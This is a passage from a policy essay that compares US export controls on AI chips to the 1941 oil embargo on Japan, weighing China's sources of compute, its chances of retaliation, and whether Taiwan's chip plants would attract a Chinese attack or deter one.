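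Congress is likely to push for more controls. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, of endangering national security for profit. Huang testified that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them (The Straits Times, *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*).

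A bill called the MATCH Act would press the Netherlands and Japan to sell China less chipmaking equipment. Chim Lee, an analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit, told CNA that this was likely to be "a pretty big red line" for Beijing. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, shortly before several deadlines.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 5 January 2027 | Comments close on the proposed US tariffs |
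| 10 January | The tariff truce and China's pause on its October 2025 rare-earth controls expire |
| 19 January | Comments close on the remote-access rule |
| 25 January | US hearing on the tariffs begins |
| 27 January | China's suspension of the minerals ban expires |
| 17 February | Data centres already serving Chinese customers need licences |

### Where China's compute comes from

The best published estimates of China's rented and smuggled compute come from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, and Hutong Research, an independent Chinese advisory firm. Before the November rule, the IFP projected that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute by renting overseas and another 7% from smuggled chips. Sigrid Wang of Hutong told The Straits Times that overseas data centres already supplied about 30%.

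| Source | Estimated size | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rented capacity abroad | About 30% of compute in 2026 (Hutong), and nearly a third by the end of 2027 (IFP) | Needs a US licence above 12 million TPP |
| Smuggled chips | 7% by the end of 2027 (IFP) | Under investigation, with tighter rules in five countries |
| Licensed imports | Nearly 900,000 chips approved (US licensing data), with far fewer delivered | Nvidia has stopped shipping, and Beijing restricts entry |
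| Chinese chips and older imports | Most of the rest | Short of manufacturing capacity |

The IFP also projected that rented capacity would grow from the equivalent of 1 million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. If 2.8 million was nearly a third of the total, China would have had the equivalent of about 9 million H100s by the end of 2027. If the new rule froze rented capacity at 1 million and changed nothing else, China would have about 7.2 million, or 20% less. If China lost all its rented capacity, it would have about 6.2 million, or 31% less. These rough figures probably understate the loss if the IFP had counted on continuing H200 imports, but they would overstate it if BIS grants many licences or enforces the rule loosely.

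The estimates of smuggling are the weakest. Smugglers do not report their sales, and investigators mostly learn about the schemes that fail.

China cannot quickly replace foreign chips because it can design AI chips faster than it can manufacture them. Wang estimates that Nvidia still had 55% of the Chinese market for AI chips in 2025. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main model, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. If both figures are roughly right, Beijing was refusing about the same number of Nvidia H200s, which were waiting in Hong Kong. Each H200 is more powerful than a 910C.

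Huawei depends on SMIC to make its chips. SMIC was running at 98% of capacity in November 2026, and DeepSeek and other buyers faced waits of more than a year for the latest Chinese chips, according to Benjamin Ho of Maybank, a Malaysian bank. The 98% probably covers all of SMIC's factories, most of which make older kinds of chip, so it is a poor measure of how many AI chips SMIC produces. The waiting times are better evidence of a shortage.

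Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system uses 384 processors and can rival an Nvidia system with 72 on some measures, Wang told The Straits Times. It costs about $8 million, which smaller developers cannot afford, and it needs more than five times as many processors as Nvidia's system, while China is short of processors. Ho expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to cope best because they invested early in their own data centres, while start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax may have to rent from these larger rivals.

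Investors took a similar view of who would gain and lose. The day after BIS published the rule, shares in MiniMax fell by as much as 6.5% and shares in SMIC rose by as much as 9%.

### Self-reliance and retaliation

China has used the truce to reduce its need for American technology. On 5 November 2025, six days after the Busan meeting, it told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. In December it began requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. In January 2026 it told companies to stop using cybersecurity software from more than a dozen American and Israeli firms. The state had already put 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, into a third national chip fund in 2024.

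Chinese AI companies would generally prefer Nvidia's chips. By keeping most H200s out, Beijing has accepted slower AI progress for now and protected demand for chips from Huawei and its competitors. A scholar who advises the government on AI told The Straits Times that he saw the American restrictions as "a window period to grow ourselves". Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong thinks that Beijing wants to end its reliance on the United States within two to three years. That timeline is ambitious because SMIC still cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines.

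China has also given itself more legal power to retaliate. In April 2026 its cabinet, the State Council, authorised officials to investigate and punish foreign governments and companies that discriminate against Chinese supply chains. Rules issued six days later allow countermeasures against states that apply their laws abroad, as the United States does when it regulates foreign fabs. Officials also discussed limiting exports of advanced solar manufacturing equipment to the United States that month. China had already used mineral controls against Japan in a separate dispute, restricting heavy rare earths in January and sales to 20 Japanese organisations in February.

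Chinese leaders describe the chip controls as an attempt to stop their country from developing. In March 2023 Xi said that Western countries led by the United States were carrying out "containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. In April 2024 he told Biden that if the United States insisted on holding back China's high-tech industry, China would not "sit back and watch". At their last meeting, in Lima that November, he named four red lines: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political system, and China's right to development.

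Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun used similar language about the November 2026 rule, saying that the United States had abused export controls and was "unjustifiably suppressing the development of China's high-tech industries". Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told The Business Times that the controls upset Beijing more than almost anything except perhaps Taiwan.

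Chinese officials have an interest in sounding angry before a negotiation, and they have usually acted more mildly than they spoke. A week after the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures in November 2026, it extended the suspension of the minerals ban. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that Beijing's decision would depend on whether Washington changed the restrictions themselves (*China warns Nvidia’s Jensen Huang comeback doesn’t end ‘malicious’ risks from US*).

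China has announced no military response to the chip controls. Its largest exercises around Taiwan in these years followed political events, such as the visit of Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, in August 2022 and the inauguration of President Lai Ching-te in May 2024. The response with the most direct military effect has been China's ban on supplying American military users, which makes it harder for the United States to obtain materials for weapons. China kept this ban during the truce.

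## Is compute the new oil? Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

### From crude oil to compute

People compared chips with oil long before anyone used the comparison to warn of war with China. Jerry Sanders, who ran the American chipmaker AMD, told two rival executives over dinner that semiconductors were "the crude oil of the 1980s", according to Views Bangladesh's *The tale of chip war*. All three were losing ground to Japanese chipmakers and wanted help from Washington. Phenomenal World's *Semi-Politics* (2023) records a similar nickname, "crude oil of the information age".

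The better-known slogan is "Data is the new oil". The British mathematician Clive Humby used it as the title of a speech to American advertisers in 2006, according to *Data as a commodity*, a page by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator. Joshua New, in *Why Do People Still Think Data Is the New Oil?*, accepts that the economy needs both data and oil but calls the analogy fundamentally flawed. One difference is that many people can use the same data at once without using it up.

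The historian Chris Miller applied the slogan to chips instead of data. In a passage from his book *Chip War* that Energy Skeptic quotes, he argues that processing power, rather than data, limits AI. In *Are Semiconductors the New Oil?*, an interview about the book, Miller (2022) agrees that China spends more on imported chips than on imported oil. That comparison counts all chips, including many that leave China again in phones and computers, so it is a poor measure of how badly China needs AI chips.

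Miller thinks chips matter even more politically than oil because so few places make them. In *Are Microchips the New Oil?*, an interview for the investment firm William Blair, he points out that Saudi Arabia produces 10–15% of the world's oil, while Taiwan produces 90% of the most advanced semiconductors. The South China Morning Post column *Computer chips are new oil and Taiwan new Saudi Arabia* makes the same comparison. But a comparison with 1941 should use the oil market Japan faced then, which was also concentrated. In 1940 the United States alone produced more than 60% of the world's oil.

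By 2026 the comparison had appeared in official documents. When the US State Department launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure AI supply chains among friendly countries, it said that the 20th century ran on oil and steel and that "the 21st century runs on compute and the minerals that feed it" (Evertiq, *US launches “Pax Silica” initiative to secure global AI supply chains*, 2026).

The fullest case for the comparison is IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, which argues that compute, like oil, is scarce, concentrated, controllable and useful to both economies and armed forces. It cites the 1941 embargo as evidence that denying oil gave the Allies a major advantage over Japan, but leaves out that Japan responded by going to war. That response matters to anyone deciding whether to deny chips, though perhaps not to an analyst who only wants to know whether denial weakens a rival.

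### The Pearl Harbor version

In *Japan's Path to World War II Shows Risks of Trump's Huawei Ban*, published by Bloomberg Opinion, James Gibney compares the 2019 blacklisting of Huawei with the 1941 freeze of Japanese assets. He focuses on what economic pressure does inside governments. In 1941, he argues, it shortened Japanese leaders' time horizons and strengthened those who wanted war. On the American side, he says, Acheson's committee turned a flexible freeze into a total one, and the United States set stiff terms for resuming trade. Gibney acknowledges the main differences: China had not invaded its neighbours, its economy was far more entwined with the American one, and both countries had nuclear weapons. He does not predict another Pearl Harbor, nor does he explain why a company's loss of its suppliers would give the Chinese state a reason to fight.

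The National Interest's 2020 essay *Could Donald Trump's War Against Huawei Trigger a Real War With China?* suggests that China might seize Taiwan to solve its chip problem, since Huawei's best chips came from TSMC there and Beijing already claimed the island. The essay estimates that captured factories could give China one or two years to develop its own technology. It considers this possible but unlikely, partly because it expects the American ban to be "more bark than bite". The United States did enforce the ban, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September, but China did not attack. This one case doesn't show that such an attack is impossible, but it is evidence against the idea that losing TSMC's chips would be enough by itself to cause one. The essay also treats a threat to Huawei almost as a threat to China, though China's navy does not depend on Huawei's 5G equipment to sail the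 way Japan's depended on oil.

Around the embargo's eightieth anniversary, Gal Luft argued in the South China Morning Post's *Beware a new generation of ‘Washington Warriors’ bent on deterring China* that the danger lay instead with hawkish advisers and mid-level officials who commit a president to more than he chose. He did not discuss chips, but his point applies to them because BIS now decides many licences case by case and could refuse them all without a new rule. So far Washington has used this discretion both to grant licences and to refuse them.

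The October 2022 rules made the oil comparison more common. A week after they appeared, the Washington Examiner's *Biden's justified semiconductor restrictions bring a war with China closer* argued that the rules were necessary but dangerous, because similar controls had led Japan to attack before it lost the means to fight. A year later, in the talk Pringle reported, Dalio made the argument in one sentence but didn't say what China's armed forces would run out of.

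By 2025 some writers' arguments no longer relied on a shortage. Andrew Latham, a professor of international relations, argues in National Security Journal's *How the U.S.-China War of 2025 Could Begin over Tariffs and Trade* that a "slow-motion tech chokehold" could provoke China as effectively as a blockade if its leaders came to believe that waiting would only weaken them. He thinks war is not likely soon. He moves from American restrictions to a possible Chinese strike without discussing China's own chipmaking or its power to retaliate economically.

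Praveen Swami's article in ThePrint, *Trump’s economic coercion to secure US hegemony feels like it’s 1940s all over again*, is about tariffs rather than chips. He argues that Japan attacked because it feared falling further behind the West, but he concedes that China, unlike Japan then, is not short of resources or industry. He also wrongly puts the freeze on Japanese funds first among the sanctions, when it came after the restrictions on aircraft, metals and scrap.

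Writers in 2026 have used the analogy for different purposes. Naked Capitalism's *Diplomacy, and Politics Before the Japanese Attack on Pearl Harbor* (2026) presents the sanctions on Japan as a precursor of today's, but wrongly claims that Washington had not restricted trade before December 1940. Glyn Ford's *Rode to war*, in Chartist, more accurately describes a series of embargoes that began in 1938. *The U.S. Chip Ban Isn't a Strategy. It's a Countdown*, an online essay, claims that the ban gave the United States about five years and that nobody in power has explained what happens afterwards. In that version time is running out for the country that imposed the ban, not for its target as in 1941. Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Panic* likens Washington, rather than Beijing, to Japan in the 1930s, because a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive had replaced an argument about policy.

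The historian Michael Barnhart, who wrote a book on Japan's search for economic security, makes a broader comparison in ChinaTalk's *What the Lead Up to Pearl Harbor Says About US-China Relations Today*. The interview draws parallels in the drive for self-reliance, the bureaucratic fights over sanctions and each side's misreading of the other. These parallels can hold even if chips are nothing like oil.

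### How the two goods differ

Oil can be burned only once, but a chip that trains a model this month can train another next month. A country that can no longer buy chips therefore keeps the computing power it has, apart from chips that fail, whereas Japan's oil stock shrank every day, even while its fleet was in port.

Rented compute is an exception. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia has no stock and loses access the day the owner ends the contract. In this respect, the November 2026 rule on remote access resembles the oil embargo more than the ban on chip sales does, though it still allows small rentals.

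Chips also lose value because newer ones are so much better. Moore's law originally predicted that the number of transistors on the most cost-effective chip would double every year, and Miller puts the recent pace at about a doubling every two years. By BIS's measure of processing power, Nvidia's B200 is more than seven times as powerful as the A100, which came out about four years earlier. A barrel of oil stored in 1937 was just as useful in 1941, so Japan could prepare for an embargo by buying early. A country that hoards chips can get through the first few years of a ban, but its hoard will do a shrinking share of the world's computing.

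It is also easier to switch oil suppliers than chip suppliers. A refinery can usually process crude from several countries, though warships and aircraft need different products. AI developers write programs for one maker's chips, most often with Nvidia's CUDA software, and moving them to Huawei's chips takes engineers months. Suddenly losing Nvidia's chips would therefore do more harm than the number of chips lost suggests, but most of the work of switching has to be done only once. The pseudonymous newsletter writer Jordamøn (2026), in *Two Can Play at That Game*, reports that Huawei's Ascend 950PR chip already runs DeepSeek's V4 model for its users. This is only partial evidence that Chinese developers can do without Nvidia, because running a finished model on new chips is easier than training one on them.

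Unlike oil deposits, fabs are located where people choose to build them. Gretzinger argues in *The Compute Bloc* that the analogy fails here, because many states have some oil, whereas chips depend on a supply chain with few suppliers at each stage. *If Compute is the New Oil, War in the Gulf Significantly Raises the Stakes*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws nearly the opposite conclusion about power. It argues that compute depends on chips, software, energy and data centres, so no country could capture it at a single point and gain the dominance that oil embargoes gave.

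Having few suppliers makes a cutoff of AI chips easier to start, but those suppliers are in several countries, which have to keep agreeing to maintain it. For the country under embargo, the more important difference is whether it can develop its own supply over time. Japan could not create large oilfields at home or make enough fuel from coal. China has an alternative to conquest because it can build fabs, although it may need many years and may never catch up.

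Military need is probably the largest difference between oil and chips. Modern armed forces do depend on chips. Miller notes that one of the industry's first big orders was for the guidance computer of the Minuteman II nuclear missile, and that armies in Ukraine use chips to find targets, communicate and steer weapons. But weapons need relatively few chips, and mostly older kinds. In *US-China Chip War with the Chip Avengers*, a ChinaTalk panel held soon after the October 2022 rules, host Jordan Schneider suggested that a laboratory producing one silicon wafer a day might make enough for China's missiles. Doug O'Laughlin, a chip industry analyst, doubted it, because China's whole academic system could make only about as much as TSMC does in three hours. Another analyst, Jay Goldberg, expected the Chinese military to get what it needed through shell companies. O'Laughlin also mentioned a report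 that 40% of the Chinese chips Russia was importing for its war were defective, which suggests that an army can keep fighting with a very poor supply.

This could change. IAPS expects that compute may become directly convertible into many kinds of mental work as AI agents improve. If armed forces came to rely on such agents every day for intelligence, planning and cyber operations, losing compute would have an immediate effect, like losing staff. A chip embargo would still leave them with the chips they already owned.

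Better software also lets a country do more with the chips it has. IAPS notes that DeepSeek's V3 matched GPT-4, a model from the previous year, at about a tenth of the training cost, through more efficient methods and better chips. No engineer in 1941 could have made a battleship run on a tenth of its fuel. But efficiency helps everyone. James Sanders, a researcher quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, explains that reaching a given level of AI ability takes less computing power each year, while advancing the frontier takes more. He expects China to be a fast follower rather than a leader under the controls. Martijn Rasser, who also spoke to The Cipher Brief, says efficiency and raw compute "aren't substitutes at the frontier".

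Some critics of the controls even argue that scarcity helps China by forcing it to innovate. IAPS answers that if having less compute were an advantage, countries would put tariffs on AI chips instead of making deals to import them. Beijing has since blocked most H200s, which weakens IAPS's example. It weakens the argument less, because Beijing blocked them to protect Chinese chipmakers, not because it saw an advantage in having less compute.

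Domestic production is the hardest substitute to judge. Jordamøn reports that Huawei aims to make 750,000 of its 950PR chips in 2026, and that SMIC plans to double its production at the 7-nanometre generation. The companies may miss these targets, and CEPA's *Compute AI Bubble or Bottleneck* reports that Huawei's chips still trail Nvidia's for training the most advanced models. Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) observes that the debate has moved from whether controls can contain China to how long they can delay it. Japan in 1941 could not expect to outlast the oil embargo through domestic production.

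### How the restrictions differ

| | Oil in 1941 | AI chips, 2022 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All oil from American, British and Dutch suppliers | The strongest chips and machines, with some weaker chips sold under licence |
| Money | Frozen | Free to spend |
| Pace | Three years of limits on other goods, then oil stopped within a week | New rules about once a year, with several reversals |
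| Terms for lifting | Leave Indochina and China, and in effect abandon the alliance with Germany | None announced |
| Economic retaliation | Weak, since Americans could do without Japanese silk | Strong, since American industry needs Chinese minerals |

The chip controls look more gradual in hindsight than they did at the start. Reva Goujon of the Rhodium Group told the ChinaTalk panel that the government issued the October 2022 rules in a barrage and had not "incrementally trickled" them out. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics noted that BIS set its limits at levels Chinese companies had already reached. He concluded that Washington wanted to roll back existing capabilities, whereas earlier policy had aimed to slow future ones. Prospect theory implies that such a rollback was the most provocative form the rules could have taken, yet China's first responses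 were mild.

The lack of US terms for lifting the chip controls could be reassuring or alarming. The United States has not told China to withdraw from anywhere in return for chips, so Beijing does not have to abandon a war to get them. But Beijing also has no concession to offer that would end the controls, and Latham sees "no clear offramp". Goldberg asked what the rules were meant to achieve, and Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead has no natural stopping point.

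China has obtained relief from US chip controls in exchange for minerals, as it did when the H20 returned to the market in 2025. Esposito and Sergi (2026), in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, describe a three-way standoff between Congress, the White House and the chip industry that has made American policy hard to read. This uncertainty harms China, but it also makes it reasonable for China to wait, since the next change may be in its favour.

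In 2022 the ChinaTalk panel thought China had few good ways to retaliate, and Goldberg expected batteries and machine tools to give it some leverage within several years. China gained leverage sooner than that, through minerals. According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, China stopped all rare earth exports to every country in mid-May 2025, after the US Commerce Department clarified its rules on Huawei's Ascend chips. Japan could not do comparable harm in 1941 without using force. Economic retaliation can also escalate, but it gives Beijing a way to respond that has already worked.

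Matthew Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, has suggested using chips to prevent a war. *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* (Pottinger, 2023) asks whether the United States and its allies should further restrict chipmaking tools, including those for older chips, to prolong China's reliance on imports. If China still bought its chips abroad, it would have a lot to lose by attacking. This approach resembles American oil policy before July 1941. For it to work, the chips must keep flowing and Chinese leaders must believe that they will.

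### A stock that runs out and a share that shrinks

Estimates of how much compute China has vary widely. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, recorded in October 2026, Aqib Zakaria estimated that China had around a million H100-equivalents and access to almost another million through rented data centres abroad, while the United States had more than 30 million. His first figure apparently counts only Chinese-designed chips and leaves out older Nvidia imports. IAPS cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate that the United States has 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China 15%, a ratio of only five to one.

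The following illustration uses invented numbers, though the starting amounts of compute are close to Zakaria's. One country has lost its oil imports. It holds 100 units of oil, produces 10 a year and uses 60, so it can calculate when it will run out:

time left = stock ÷ (yearly use − yearly production) = 100 ÷ (60 − 10) = 2 years

Another country has lost its chip imports. It has 2 million H100-equivalents, and a tenth of its stock fails or goes out of service each year. Its fabs add 1 million in the first year, 1.4 million in the second, and 400,000 more each year after that:

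next year's stock = 0.9 × this year's stock + new chips made at home

The rest of the world starts with 30 million and grows by 60% a year.

| Year | Oil left (units) | Chips with no new supply (millions) | Chips with home production (millions) | Rest of the world (millions) | Share of world compute, with home production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 30 | 6.3% |
| 1 | 50 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 48 | 5.5% |
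| 2 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 77 | 4.9% |
| 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 5.3 | 123 | 4.2% |
| 4 | 0 | 1.3 | 7.0 | 197 | 3.4% |
| 5 | 0 | 1.2 | 8.9 | 315 | 2.8% |

The oil country cannot fight after the second year, so it has to decide whether to go to war before then. The chip country has more computing power every year, and even if it made no chips, it would still have nearly 60% of its original stock after five years. Its share of world compute falls by about 0.7 percentage points a year, but the harm from waiting never jumps sharply from one year to the next, so its leaders can always wait another year to see whether things improve.

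A cutoff of rented compute would be more abrupt. If half of the original 2 million were rented, the country's total would drop to 1 million overnight. With the same home production, it would be back at 1.9 million a year later and would pass 3 million the year after that. This would be a serious setback, but here too there is no date after which recovery is impossible.

The same table can still alarm a government. The country's stock more than quadruples, but its share falls by more than half, and its gap with the rest of the world grows from 28 million to about 306 million. If its leaders think compute will decide military power, they may fear that a stronger rival will later force worse terms on them, which is the commitment problem that helped drive Japan to war.

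How strong this fear should be depends on growth rates that nobody knows. If domestic production doubled every year instead, the country's share would dip to 5.5%, then rise to 8.6% by the fifth year. Nick Brown, who also appears in *The Lithography Lever*, believes China could match or nearly match the United States in AI chipmaking within a decade if it keeps importing advanced lithography machines at its recent rate of about 90 a year. Chinese leaders who share his view have good reason to be patient.

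### Decline and humiliation without a shortage

Latham's argument holds despite most of these differences, because he thinks leaders go to war when they expect decline and feel that others are holding their country down, whether or not it is running out of anything. Japan's own records contain good evidence for this. Tojo feared that Japan would lose its rank, and the navy expected to fall far behind the American fleet within a few years, a shrinking share much like the one in the last column of the table.

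Japanese resentment also began well before the oil embargo. Swami describes how the other powers refused Japan's demand for racial equality after the First World War, and how a later agreement limited its fleet to 300,000 tonnes while allowing Britain and the United States 500,000 each. Chinese leaders similarly speak of containment and of a right to development. An earlier column in ThePrint even claimed that the chip sanctions condemn China to being a second-rate power. American writing can reinforce this impression. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) tells democracies that they have a narrow window to pull ahead. A Chinese reader could easily take this as advice to make the American lead permanent.

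Economic self-interest might not deter such leaders. Miller agrees that invading Taiwan would hurt China's economy, but he warns that Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine showed how little an autocrat may care about the economy. He worries that Xi has come to value national pride and influence more than economic output.

The best reply also comes from 1941, when Japan's leaders set a date for war only after the oil stopped, although they already knew about the American shipbuilding programme. The evidence is imperfect, since Japan was already expanding and the worst of its naval decline was still ahead. But it suggests that Japan's leaders were anxious about their shrinking share of naval power and acted only when their oil was running out. The Soviet Union fell further behind in computing for decades without attacking the countries that withheld the technology.

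Humiliation is also a weaker motive for war in China's case. The United States asked Japan to give up its war in China, a retreat the Japanese army could not have hidden. The chip controls don't require Beijing to back down publicly. Beijing has even turned away H200s that Washington had approved, and so has been able to present going without American chips as its own choice.

A country's share of world compute is also a doubtful measure of its power. The Internet Governance Project cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that national power depends more on using a new technology across the economy than on developing it first. A country with 3% of the world's compute could still use AI widely in its factories and armed forces, particularly as AI of a given ability becomes cheaper to run. Chinese officials who accept Ding's argument have less reason to panic about falling behind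 at the frontier.

On present evidence, the reply seems stronger than Latham's case, at least on chips. Much of the decline he describes has other causes, including youth unemployment, a collapsing property market and the alliances forming around China. If the United States lifted every chip control, most of the problems he lists would remain. His argument plausibly explains why a worried great power might start a war, but chips are only one of its worries, and Swami's concession about China's industrial strength makes that worry less acute.

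Controls on chipmaking machines could make the danger more acute than controls on chips do. In the illustration, the country can wait because its fabs produce more each year. If a machine ban held their output at 1 million chips a year, its share would fall to 1.6% after five years, and its leaders could no longer expect to recover. Brown wants to cut off the machines, and ChinaTalk's summary of the discussion suggests that a gradual, long-term restriction may be less likely to set off another rare-earths crisis. That may be right about the immediate response, but if trade expectations theory is correct, Chinese leaders' expectations about future supply matter more than how quickly the rules take effect. A slow restriction that they expect to be permanent could then still convince them that waiting is hopeless.

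## Taiwan's chip plants and the Dutch East Indies

In 1942 Japan captured the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies to replace the oil it could no longer buy. If China went to war for chips, its target would presumably be Taiwan, which is about 110 miles from the mainland and is where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips.

Michael Turton, a columnist for the Taipei Times (2021), drew this parallel eighteen months before the October 2022 controls. He argued that depending on a territory makes an expansionist country want it more, in reply to writers who thought China's reliance on TSMC would keep it from attacking. Besides Japan, he cited Germany, which invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 while relying on Soviet grain and oil. In his account, a dependent country can reorganise its economy to need less of a good, find other suppliers, make the good itself or conquer whoever has it. He thought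 China was pursuing both home production and conquest.

The chip controls seem to strengthen this argument, because they make it harder for China to find other suppliers. When the controls came out, the Washington Examiner called Taiwan's position in chipmaking the "Achilles' heel" of American policy, since new chip plants in the United States would not open before 2024.

A few people in China have openly proposed seizing Taiwan's chip plants. *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan* (McCallion, 2022) reports that a Chinese economist said in 2022 that "we must seize TSMC" if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. Pottinger cites a 2021 video whose title said that China could nationalise TSMC immediately. These statements are weak evidence of government policy, and the economist was talking about sanctions far broader than the chip controls.

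### What an occupier would capture

Japanese crews could repair the damaged wells in the Indies within months because the oil was still in the ground. A fab in Taiwan makes chips with foreign materials and machines, mostly to foreign designs, so a country that captured one would still depend on foreign suppliers.

ASML's most advanced machines are the hardest to replace. According to a Brookings Institution description quoted in Stratechery's *Chips and China*, a laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, striking each one twice. The second hit vaporises the tin, which gives off extreme ultraviolet light, and mirrors direct that light onto the silicon. A machine has more than 100,000 parts, including mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from TRUMPF, both German companies. Fabs also need machines from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and specialty chemicals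 that come mostly from Japan.

The table shows what a captured fab could lose if fighting disrupted it and the suppliers withdrew.

| Lost supply | Where it comes from | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Steady electricity | Taiwanese power stations, which burn imported coal and gas | A sudden shutdown damages machines at once, and repairs take months or years |
| Engineers and technicians | TSMC's own staff | Output and quality fall within days |
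| Technical support and software | The United States, the Netherlands and Japan | Faults pile up within days or weeks |
| Chemicals and silicon wafers | Mainly Japan | Production stops when stocks run out, probably within weeks or months |
| Spare parts | The United States, Europe and Japan | Machines drop out one by one over months |
| New machines | ASML and its American and Japanese counterparts | The fab falls behind its competitors over several years |

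McCallion quotes the repair times from a 2021 report by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The other timings are rough inferences from how often a fab uses each supply. The actual times would depend on how much material the occupier found in storage and how much China could make itself.

The most advanced lines might stop much sooner. ASML and TSMC have reportedly developed a way to disable the chipmaking machines remotely after a hostile takeover (Pham and Scholten 2026, *The Chain of Peace*). Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's factories "not operable".

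China could still gain something from the plants. In 2022 seven of TSMC's 26 fabs were more than 20 years old, and Chinese engineers could probably restart some of them, though China already makes many chips of the kind they produce. The newer machines might help more, because SMIC has made fairly advanced chips on older ASML equipment and more such equipment could ease its shortage of capacity. Chinese engineers could also take apart ASML's best machines to learn from them, much as the Soviet Union studied the factories it removed from Germany. But these benefits would come slowly, and only if the machines survived.

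Japan's transport problem was getting the oil home. China could fly a year's output of AI chips across the strait in a few cargo planes, but it would have trouble getting supplies into the fabs, because the governments that host TSMC's suppliers could order them to stop deliveries.

### A takeover without a battle

All of this assumes that the suppliers would withdraw. *Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023) describes how China might gain control of TSMC without damaging its plants or losing its suppliers. In this scenario, China holds months of live-fire exercises around Taiwan in 2027 and makes ships and aircraft stop for inspection at Chinese ports and airports. Insurers warn shipping companies to stay away, Taiwan runs short of food and fuel, and TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion. Chinese state companies then offer to buy 51% of TSMC, which would cost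 about $153 billion at the new price. China will guarantee safe passage to the island if Taiwan accepts, but the exercises may continue if it refuses.

Washington could respond by cutting off TSMC's supplies. But Collins and Erickson think that allies and powerful American interests might refuse to go along because they need the chips. China could encourage them to refuse by continuing to sell chips to everyone, including American companies. Collins and Erickson point out that the United States had avoided serious sanctions on Russian oil for more than a year for fear of the cost at home, and that TSMC matters far more to American business than Russian oil does.

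The possibility of a forced sale that left the plants running is a serious problem for the claim that they would be worthless to China. Governments would be under great pressure to cut off supplies after a bloody invasion, but many would be tempted to do business with the new owners after a sale.

Collins and Erickson consider the scenario unlikely. TSMC's staff might refuse to work for Beijing or quietly sabotage equipment, and even slightly careless work could ruin production. American investors hold much of the company's stock, so US courts and regulators could try to block a forced sale. Taiwan could also give its government a "golden share", a special holding that would let it veto a takeover.

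Like a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, Japan's move into southern Indochina in July 1941 was an attempt at pressure, and it led to the US oil embargo. A blockade would carry the same kind of risk for China, since it could provoke a much wider cutoff than the present chip controls. However, China's opponents need Taiwan's chips more than Japan's opponents needed oil from the Indies.

### Do the plants protect Taiwan?

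Many people in Taiwan believe that the plants act as a "silicon shield". A war would probably close them, which would hurt both China and the United States, so China has a reason not to attack and the United States has a reason to defend the island.

Pham and Scholten think this explanation gives TSMC too much credit. If TSMC could make advanced chips using only Taiwanese supplies, they argue, China would have a good reason to invade, because it could seize the fabs and run them. In their view, TSMC's dependence on companies in several other countries protects Taiwan. They call this arrangement a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers interlocked their shields. They contrast chip production with the oil that Japan seized and the oil, gas and farmland that Russia wanted in Ukraine, all of which an invader could gain by taking territory.

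Pham and Scholten explain well why China would gain little by seizing the fabs, but their argument is less convincing as an explanation of why China has not attacked. A government that wants Taiwan for political reasons may not care whether the fabs work afterwards. The fabs would deter such a government only if losing their chips would harm the rest of its economy, which is the silicon shield argument again. Pham and Scholten also concede that their mechanism works less well against blockades and other pressure than against a full invasion.

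McCallion, a fellow at Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a restrained American foreign policy, thinks Taiwan's chips do little either to attract a Chinese attack or to deter one. If economic losses can deter Beijing, he argues, it will wait to attack until it can make its own chips. If it is willing to accept the much greater losses of a war with the United States, losing Taiwan's chips will not stop it.

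He concludes that the United States should not go to war to protect its chip supply. An industry study he cites estimated that a year without Taiwan's contract chipmakers would cost electronics makers worldwide $490 billion in revenue. A RAND study estimated that a year of severe war would shrink the American economy by 5–10% and China's by 25–35%. Based on the size of the American economy in 2022, the low end of its loss would be about $1.3 trillion.

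McCallion's argument about deterrence is slightly too simple, because the losses from a war add up. The prospect of losing the chips might deter a leader who was almost willing to accept the other losses. His comparison of costs is stronger, but it covers only chips. Americans who want to defend Taiwan because it is a democracy, or to keep their allies' confidence, could accept all his figures and still disagree with him.

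Pottinger, who is much more hawkish, takes a similar view of the shield. He wrote in 2023 that if a shield existed, Beijing did not yet fear it, and that chips were unlikely to be a primary factor for or against an invasion.

### Threatening to disable the plants

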